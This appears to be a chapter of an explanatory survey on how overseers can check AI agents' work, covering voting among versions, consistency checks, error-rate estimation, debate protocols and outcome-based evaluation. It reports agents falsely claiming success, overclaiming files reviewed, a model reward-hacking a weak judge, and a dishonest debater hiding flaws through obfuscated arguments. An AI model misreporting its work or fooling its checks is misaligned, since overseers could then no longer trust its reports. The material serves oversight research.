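The railway could do this cheaply by giving the same request to three agents and running a week of recorded purchases through all three versions of the payment service. If one version ignores a second identical charge within a minute and the other two don't, their results will differ for the passenger who bought a second ticket for a friend. Nobody has to think of that case in advance, as the author of a test would, if it occurs in the week's records. However, all three agents start from the same request, so an error in it can end up in every version.

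A vote among versions of a program has an advantage over a vote among checks that only accept or reject, because two faulty versions can produce different wrong outputs, and then neither can outvote a correct version. Two checks that are wrong about the same work always agree, since only one wrong verdict is possible. The advantage shrinks when there are few possible outputs, as when the only options are one charge or two.

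The comparison also works only if a program can match the outputs. This is simple for amounts of money but harder for market analyses, because two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common.

Developers of language models often use a variant that takes fewer resources, in which one model answers the same question many times and they use the most common answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released in 2024, and using the most common one raised its average score on four sets of questions from 68.4% to 72.2%. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of the questions, so for many questions the model gave a correct answer but gave a wrong one more often.

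### Relations that right answers must satisfy

A metamorphic relation, like the rule that two tickets cost twice as much as one, lets a tester compare a single program with itself. For a sine routine she can use sin(π − x) = sin x, and run it on 1.234 and on π − 1.234. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed using such relations to turn a test that a program has passed into new tests that it might fail. (T. Y. Chen is not the Chen of N-version programming.)

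One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it. The program correctly finds 25 at position 6. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming that it is faulty anyway and searching for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7. The program finds neither, because a bug makes it skip one entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. The search for 25 succeeded only because 25 was not one of the skipped entries.

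Each relation catches only some errors. A sine routine that always returns 0 satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, and so does one that returns twice the right value. Adding the relation sin² x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 exposes both. A routine that returns every value with the wrong sign still satisfies both relations, so the tester needs another check, such as sin(π/2) = 1.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to AI models whose answers no person can grade. The method uses related questions whose true answers must also be related in a known way. If the model's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

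Fluri and colleagues' clearest case is chess, where programs play far better than people. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. They tested the program Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 such positions. On its scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force mate. Even a beginner who can't judge either estimate can see that they conflict.

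Failures were more common in language models. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of two events and for the probability of each given the other. These four numbers must satisfy Bayes' rule, but in 58.8% of cases they were badly inconsistent. They also gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, along with altered versions of each. For 78 suspects, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

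These results show that consistency checks find real errors, but Fluri and colleagues caution that a model that passes simple checks may still be wrong. For example, a forecaster that gives 50% to every event and to its opposite always satisfies the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 100%, but its forecasts are useless.

A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measured how closely consistency and accuracy go together in forecasting. It treated each forecaster as a bookmaker and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning from its odds. For example, a forecaster that gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance loses money to anyone who bets against both. Across a range of language models, the guaranteed profit on some of the ten checks had a correlation above 0.9 with the inaccuracy of the forecasts,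 while other checks gave little information about accuracy. An overseer could therefore use the informative checks to compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

In Paleka and colleagues' data, consistency was a sign of a good forecaster, but making a forecaster more consistent didn't make it more accurate. When they adjusted its answers to pass chosen checks, it improved on those checks but not on others.

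Newer models still have this problem, although there is now some evidence that repairing inconsistencies can help. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. For each question, another model wrote related questions, such as whether the opposite or a broader event would happen, and the forecaster answered them all separately. They then tried several ways of reconciling the answers and measured how each changed the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

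| Method | Change in forecasting error |
| --- | --- |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest fully consistent set | −2.8% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% |
| Average ten separate forecasts of the same event | −6.6% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |

Two of these methods removed every inconsistency that Yuan and colleagues measured, yet one barely improved accuracy and the other made it worse. The trained model did best, even though it left some inconsistencies. Without access to the forecaster's reasoning, its gain fell to 2.7%. An inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but deciding which to change requires information about the events. The trained model also needed known outcomes, which came from questions already settled.

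### Estimating error rates from disagreement

A plain vote gives every check the same weight. Suppose one good check errs 5% of the time and two poor ones err 40% of the time, whether or not the output is correct. If the good check rejects an output and both poor ones accept it, a majority vote accepts it. But if 80% of the agent's outputs are correct and the checks err independently, Bayes' rule gives this output only a 32% chance of being correct. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by 1.5, while the rejection divides them by 19. An overseer who knew the error rates could weight the verdicts accordingly, but measuring those rates directly requires knowing which outputs are correct.

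Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the rates without that knowledge. Their subject was medical records, in which several observers may report different things about a patient whose true condition nobody knows. Applied to an agent's work, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Guess which outputs are correct, for example by majority vote.
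2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out each check's false acceptance and false rejection rates and the share of work that is correct.
3. Use these figures and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each output is correct, given all the verdicts on it.
4. Return to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, so that an output with a 90% chance of being correct counts as nine-tenths of a correct output and one-tenth of an incorrect one. Stop when the figures no longer change.

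The 10,000 outputs above can serve as an example, with the overseer now seeing only the verdicts. The majority accepts 7,998 outputs, and the first check rejects 379 of these, for an estimated false rejection rate of 4.7%. The majority rejects the other 2,002, and the first check accepts 181 of them, for an estimated false acceptance rate of 9.0%. Both estimates are too low because the majority and the check are sometimes wrong together. Another round gives 5.0% and 9.8%, and with further rounds the estimates settle at the true values of 5% and 10%.

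With a single check, the overseer has one acceptance rate and three unknowns: the check's two error rates and the share of work that is correct. Each added check brings two more error rates, so two checks give three facts for five unknowns. Three checks produce eight possible combinations of verdicts. Their frequencies add up to 100%, so counting them gives seven separate facts, the same as the number of unknowns.

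The count comes out this way only because of an assumption called conditional independence. Among the correct outputs, the chance that one check errs must be the same whether or not another check has erred, and likewise among the incorrect outputs. In symbols, if Y is the truth about an output and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three verdicts,

P(S₁, S₂, S₃ | Y) = P(S₁ | Y) × P(S₂ | Y) × P(S₃ | Y)

The verdicts will still tend to agree, because all three depend on whether the work is correct. The procedure attributes all of their agreement to this, so if two checks share a blind spot, it counts the resulting agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

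Even when the assumption holds, a second set of figures fits the verdicts equally well. In the example, only 20% of the work would be correct, and every check would reject 90% of the correct outputs and accept 95% of the incorrect ones. Starting from the majority vote helps the procedure avoid this second solution, assuming most checks do better than chance. The procedure may also stop at a poor solution for other reasons. Michael Jordan and his co-authors point out that the function it maximises may have more than one peak, which makes the procedure's performance hard to guarantee in theory. They use a different method to find a good starting point.

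### Weaver

Saad-Falcon and colleagues apply a related procedure to language models in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers judge each answer. Some verifiers are reward models, trained to score answers the way people would, and the rest are ordinary language models that label each answer correct or incorrect. Weaver converts the scores into yes-or-no verdicts and discards verifiers that give nearly the same verdict every time. It then estimates the remaining verifiers' error rates and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

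To estimate the error rates, Weaver uses how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same answer. Under conditional independence, with p for the share of correct answers, r for a false rejection rate and a for a false acceptance rate, verifiers 1 and 2 should both accept an answer with probability

p(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + (1 − p)a₁a₂

The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, and Weaver estimates the error rates that best match the observed frequencies across all the pairs it keeps. The table shows the share of questions each method got right. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and the average also covers one set of mathematics problems and two sets of general academic questions.

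| Method of choosing an answer | Average of four sets | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the first answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Best single reward model on a public ranking | 72.7% | 49.7% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| A perfect verifier | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Adding verifiers did little by itself. Averaging ten of them equally was barely better than taking the first answer, and on GPQA Diamond it was worse. Most of the gain came from giving accurate verifiers more weight and dropping poor ones. The models in the experiment are old by now, but it compares ways of combining the same kind of evidence, and the difference between them is large. The weighted method also takes a lot of computation, since 33 verifiers have to judge every answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cut that computation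 by more than 99.9% by training one small model to imitate the panel's combined verdicts, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy.

Weaver still needed some known answers to estimate the share of correct answers and to decide how high a score should count as a yes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that labelling 1% of the questions was enough, or about five to ten per set, but their tests leave some doubt. In one, accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% with 1% of the questions labelled and 87.5% with 5%, while another gives 87.5% at 1%. They had also used questions with known answers to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance. Even so, Weaver needed far less labelling than learning the weights directly from labelled answers, where using 1% of the data instead of all of it lowered accuracy by about 20% on average.

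Weaver's task was also easier than the railway engineer's because it only had to rank 100 answers, and if the checks' error rates are fixed, the ranking doesn't depend on how many answers are correct overall. The engineer has a single change and needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which does depend on how often the agent is right. If two of the three checks in the earlier example accept her change and one rejects it, the chance that it is correct is 95% when the agent is right 80% of the time, and 83% when it is right half the time.

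## The view that AI systems can help a weaker judge

When the checks disagree about the railway's change, the engineer has to judge it herself, and she may not be able to. The forty lines may call a library she has never used, or the agent may have rewritten two thousand files. On one view, she can still judge such work well if other AI systems help her. They can turn a question that is too hard for her into smaller ones she can answer, by looking for flaws in the work, breaking it into parts she can assess, or arguing about it in front of her.

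Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system, usually with AI help. *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who asked how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably assess. Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on two proposals that followed in 2018. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes one of them, iterated amplification, as a cycle in which a person divides a hard task into easier subtasks and weaker AI systems solve those. Developers then train the AI systems to do alone what they and the person did together, and the improved systems can help with harder tasks.

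The other proposal is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the simpler idea of critique, in which an AI system points out flaws in an answer and the judge decides whether they are real. But a criticism can have flaws of its own that the judge can't see, and so can a criticism of the criticism. In a debate, two AI systems keep answering each other until they reach a point that the judge can decide.

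### From forty lines to one

Suppose the engineer asks two agents to debate whether the change is correct. The author, the agent that wrote the change, claims that customers now pay exactly once for each purchase. The opponent replies that a passenger who buys two identical tickets twenty seconds apart gets the second one free. The author says the service will treat the two purchases as separate because they have different order numbers. The opponent answers that the function that looks for repeated charges never reads the order number and compares only the card, the amount and the time. The engineer can check this by looking for the order number in that one function, which is easier than judging whether forty lines of code work for every possible customer.

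*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. The debaters start with what a function returns, then move to a library it calls and then to the library's documentation. They end up disagreeing about whether the production system runs the version the documentation describes, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

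In Irving and colleagues' version, a debate continues until one side gives up, because the judge may feel sure too early. In one example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bali sounds better again when the second agent mentions a service that issues passports in two weeks.

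The judge hears only one of the many lines of argument the debaters could have pursued. This is enough if both debaters are strong, because the opponent would have raised the worst fault it knew of and the author would have used its best defence. This reasoning depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

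Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system that learns by debating should learn to give answers that survive criticism, and people could then use its answers without a debate each time. The engineer only wants to check one change.

### What perfect debaters could settle

To find out how much a judge could settle with perfect debaters, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. If a single AI system shows it a certificate, such as the roster for 40 drivers, the algorithm can settle the questions in NP. With two debaters, the author makes a statement x, the opponent replies with y, and the algorithm H reads the question q and both statements and returns 1 if the author wins. The author can be sure of winning exactly when

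∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that some statement x defeats every possible reply y. This lets the judge settle claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that 40 drivers are too few. If a valid roster exists, a perfect opponent will produce it, so if the opponent has none to show, the judge can conclude that there isn't one.

Each further statement adds another "for some" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which Shamir's theorem covers.

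One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting primes. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose the author claims 173, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 76 in the upper half. The opponent knows that the upper half contains only 75, so it challenges that figure. The author then has to split the upper half in the same way. After ten halvings it is defending a claim about a single number, for example that 1,003 is prime, and the judge can easily find that 1,003 is 17 × 59. For the primes below 2^100, the debate would take only 100 halvings, and the judge would do some addition and test one number.

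Shamir needed only one prover for these problems, so it isn't obvious why the judge needs two. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem no longer holds in general if the computation can consult a source that the checker knows only by asking it questions. Human judgment is such a source. The protocol for checking a long sum works because the checker can evaluate a polynomial at a random point, but nobody has a polynomial for what passengers consider fair. With two debaters, the opponent can point to the one judgment that the author got wrong, and the judge can then make that judgment herself. (Complexity theorists call any such source an oracle. It answers individual questions and needn't know whether the agent's work is correct.)

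The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge decides the final point correctly. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. The assumption of unlimited computing power has proved particularly troublesome. The best method they cite for counting the primes below 2^100 takes about 2^50 steps, or roughly a million billion. An opponent without the computing power to do the count can't identify which half to challenge.

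### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest author can exploit this. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when the number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The author splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to know which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time, so it has to guess. After a few more splits, the opponent has almost certainly chosen a range without a factor, and the author wins.

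Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also affects honest authors, because an opponent can always say that a long argument must have a flaw somewhere, and the judge can't tell whether the opponent is right. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose without prompting in earlier experiments, which suggests that it isn't limited to number theory.

One solution is doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which the author writes out every step of its argument in a form that a person could check. The opponent checks the steps and names one that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For a task that takes T steps, an honest debater needs about T log T steps, and it wins even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task,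 so if a language model drafted a contract, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand.

This means a lot of work for the author. The railway's agent would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long to write, even if the AI system's own version is short. The judge has much less work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of bits of a debate she has to read grows at most logarithmically with the size of the computation, so doubling the computation adds only a fixed number of bits to the upper limit.

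Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the author be brief again, because the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. In outline:

1. The author divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The opponent says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The author picks one subclaim and says whether the opponent's probability is too high, too low or about right.
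4. The debaters divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that the judge can decide.

The author scores only if it correctly says whether the opponent's probability is too high or too low, and its score is proportional to the size of the error. Suppose the author divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The opponent gives each a 90% chance of being true. The author will probably pick a true one, so the opponent's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the author hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so hiding a flaw from both sides adds almost nothing to the author's score.

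An honest author can win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a certain drug. If 40 out of 60 studies support it, at least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, so ρ is 4. For an argument whose 50 steps all have to be right, ρ is 50.

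An opponent can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The protocol therefore rejects some good work to avoid accepting bad work. This could be a serious limitation for software, where one wrong line can break a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the author supply enough tests that the claim doesn't depend on any one of them. For the railway, this might mean a dozen overlapping tests, several of which would fail if the service missed a charge.

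The opponent also needs a lot of computing power if the author splits its claims into many subclaims. In the proof, the opponent's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for small q. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

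### Facts that someone has to look up

Irving and colleagues remark that no argument can settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Agents' work often depends on such facts. For example, the railway's agent might report that, according to the bank's records, no customer paid twice last week. If the engineer can look at the records, a debate still helps, because the opponent can tell her which payment to look up. But she may be unable to check if the records are confidential, and in other fields checking a single fact may require a laboratory experiment.

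In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study claims that depend on outside sources like these. They cite an earlier result that no general method lets a judge check such claims with little computation when a single AI system has to convince her. Debate avoids this limit by assuming that one of the two debaters is honest. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız also prove that, in general, the judge can't check such a claim without learning confidential data, even if she spends as long on it as the original computation took.

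In one of their examples, an AI system has designed a drug molecule and wants to convince a business partner that the molecule passes a set of laboratory tests, without revealing its structure. The proof uses a simplified version, a table with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test, where 0 means a pass. The entries are random, and the AI system claims to know a row that contains only zeros. With 20 tests and 2^20 molecules, there is about a 37% chance that no such row exists. A cheating system can then pick any row and send exactly the messages that an honest system would send if that row were all zeros. The partner can expose the cheat only by looking up an entry in the row, so she must know which molecule the row stands for. A method that reliably catches cheats therefore also reveals which molecule an honest system has designed.

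Adding an opponent doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the author knows it, the opponent and the judge together face the same problem as the business partner. However, the theorem concerns a table with no pattern, while real molecules with similar structures often behave alike. The theorem rules out a method that protects the secret for every claim of this kind, but a method may still exist for particular claims.

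If the source signs its answers, the AI system can keep them secret and still make its claim easy to check. A digital signature is a code that only the source can produce but anyone can verify. The AI system collects signed answers from the laboratory, then uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that it holds signed answers that support its claim. The partner learns only that the claim is supported, and she doesn't have to ask the laboratory anything. In the same way, the railway's agent could prove that the bank's records show no double charges last week without showing the engineer anyone's card details.

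Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation that consults such a source, given a standard cryptographic assumption about hash functions. The partner no longer has to rely on an honest opponent, but she must trust the laboratory to sign only genuine answers and keep its signing key safe. The signature also doesn't show that the laboratory measured correctly.

Other recent work tries to do without an opponent or signatures. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that a single AI system can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same even if a small share of the source's answers were wrong. The judge then needs to look up only a few of the source's answers. This method requires the judge to have a description of the computation already, so it doesn't cover tasks that nobody knows how to do. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*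 (2026) has a related result for long robust computations that carry along a short proof of everything done so far, which could suit an agent that works for days. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the overseer's control of the model to return it to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a judge program to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. When two agents with different answers chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, which made the judge's task easier than it would be with arguments in words.

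Later experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew but the judges didn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work. Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design, called sandwiching, in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022. Non-experts answer questions with a model's help, and researchers measure how close they come to expert judgment. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text that a question was about, but helped less when judges could see it. That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when weaker models judged stronger ones and no information was hidden from the judges. These results suggest that debaters had helped partly by quoting text that the judge couldn't see. Other experiments from the same period showed that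 AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes report flaws that don't exist.

The railway engineer can see all of the code, so experiments that hide nothing from the judge are closer to her situation. Elasky and colleagues ran one with 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. One model wrote an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the answer for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

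| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Change in score, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
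| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false rejection rate hardly changed. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts.

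Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because neither condition was met in those pairs, we can't tell from the experiment how much each one matters. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both before relying on a critic. The railway could do this using old changes whose faults are now known.

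People may respond to debates differently from AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technical subjects, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

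A score of 57.6% is still poor, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. The percentages suggest a group of 92 people, and a group that size would score at least as well by guessing about one time in eleven. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects some false beliefs than that it produces reliable judges. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance.

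*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei had intended it. A Gemini model learned to play both author and critic on mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the debates without seeing the right answers. The author's reward was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the right answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

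Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a separate test, they trained critics using the right answers. One learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but another, which had to convince the judge of the right verdict, improved only slowly.

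## The view that only evidence from outside the work can settle it

Irving and colleagues conceded that no argument can settle how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. On another view, much of what an overseer wants to know about an agent's work is like the coin. Whether passengers still pay twice depends on what happens in their bank accounts, and the overseer can't learn that from text the agent wrote, even with a stronger judge or a better debate. She should therefore base her verdict on evidence the agent doesn't produce, such as the bank's records, a log that another system keeps, or a list of requirements that someone approved before the work began.

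Suppose the railway's agent reports that it replayed last month's repeated requests and that no customer paid twice. It could write this whether or not it ran the replay. A judge who reads only the report and accepts it with probability q will accept a false report with probability q and reject a true one with probability 1 − q. These error rates add up to 100% for any q, as they would with a coin toss. Waks and Glocker's *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) makes this argument about scientific studies. A study that lacks a certain result may be acceptable if its plan made that result optional, but unacceptable if the plan required it. A judge who sees the study but not the plan has to treat both cases alike, and may do best to give no verdict.

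*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the legal supervision of AI agents, proposes a test for such evidence. A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if some procedure can recover the true answer from the record's content. The bank's complete records pass this test for the question of who paid twice, but the agent's summary does not. The test does not cover broad qualities such as fairness and robustness.

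### Judges that read the agent's account

In practice, an agent that has failed may write a little differently from one that has succeeded, so a judge could still pick up hints. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how well AI judges do this, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. An agent succeeded if the database ended in the right state. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent told the customer it had done the job.

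Five judge models read a sample of these conversations under five sets of instructions. Advani scored each judge by AUROC, the probability that it would find a random false claim of success more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to believe that the agent had finished, regardless of what the database showed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a judge model on a related benchmark called 99% of runs failures, and that ranking the runs by its confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance.

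But the transcripts did contain useful evidence. Advani trained a simple classifier on their word frequencies, using the database outcomes as labels, and it scored 0.83 on held-out tasks. This weakens the view in one respect, because an overseer may need outside evidence for only a sample of the work, which she can use to train a simple check to recognize the agent's failures. The classifier still depended on the database for its labels, though, and judges relying on their own idea of what success looks like were often wrong.

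Agents also made fewer false claims where someone else could check. In the telecom conversations, the simulated customer could see whether the repair had worked. Only 3% of failures there came with a false claim of success, compared with 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop. Advani cautions that one such setting can't establish the cause.

The software that runs an agent can supply some of the missing evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares the files agents say they reviewed with a measurement of which files' contents reached them. The measurement is lenient, because an agent counts as having touched a file if it received a single line unique to that file. Some agents touched every file without reading every line. With a log of what reached the railway's agent, an engineer could tell whether it ever opened the file that creates order numbers,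 but not whether it understood the file.

### An agent that always reported improvement

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this view by changing what the evaluator could see while keeping the agent and the task the same. They had earlier observed a company's agent loop that accepted its own work in all 57 cycles it evaluated over about six weeks, while signups, payments and other outside measures stayed flat or at zero.

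In the experiment, an agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A program simulated the visitors. It read four properties of the site (whether the page had a clear button to click, its size, the length of its text and the number of signup steps) and calculated how many of a fixed group would sign up. Park and Choi put the simulator on a separate network and confirmed before every run that the agent couldn't reach it. After each change, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it:

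- the agent's own report, which in effect accepted everything
- a stronger model, which read the agent's summary, all the files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions can reduce signups
- the simulator, which accepted a change only if signups rose

Each evaluator controlled three runs of six changes, for a total of 54 changes. The agent called every change an improvement, but 56% brought no gain. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates. The signup figures are averages over each evaluator's three runs, which started from 33 signups.

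| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted without a gain | Real gains rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model | 9 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
| Simulator | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the simulator's rule, so the important result is in the row above. Of the changes the stronger model accepted, 44% reduced signups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real gains. Its reasons sounded sensible. It accepted a new headline section with a list of benefits because the change seemed clean, but the larger page reduced signups by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it thought they had broken some links, but they would have added 15 and 16 signups.

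Park and Choi then gave the same agent and evaluators a task whose success anyone could see in the files. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now accepted no change that failed to help, but relying on the agent's own report still meant accepting such changes in half of the cases. In an earlier version of this test, 17% of the changes the model accepted brought no gain, because the researchers had cut its input short and hadn't shown it what had changed. Park and Choi also cite a coding benchmark, EvilGenie, on which a judge model was very good at spotting agents that cheated and hidden tests added little. The view therefore doesn't apply to work such as the drivers' roster, which contains everything needed to check it.

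This is a small pilot, and Park and Choi call the manuscript a preliminary draft. The 44% is four changes out of nine, and the study used one agent model, one judge model and one open-ended task. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after registering their hypotheses. Under the original definition, an accepted change was an error only if it had exactly zero effect. Every bad change the evaluators accepted had done harm, so none would have counted as an error. Park and Choi disclose this and report both versions.

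A more serious objection is that Park and Choi chose how the simulated visitors would respond. The stronger model could work out the page's size and the length of its text, but it couldn't determine how much each mattered to those visitors. Real customers are more predictable, and a model with more information about them might judge better. Park and Choi reply that human experts have the same difficulty. In published experiments on real websites, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. That is a good reason to measure outcomes, but it leaves open whether better judges could outperform the experts.

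### What a judge has to be shown

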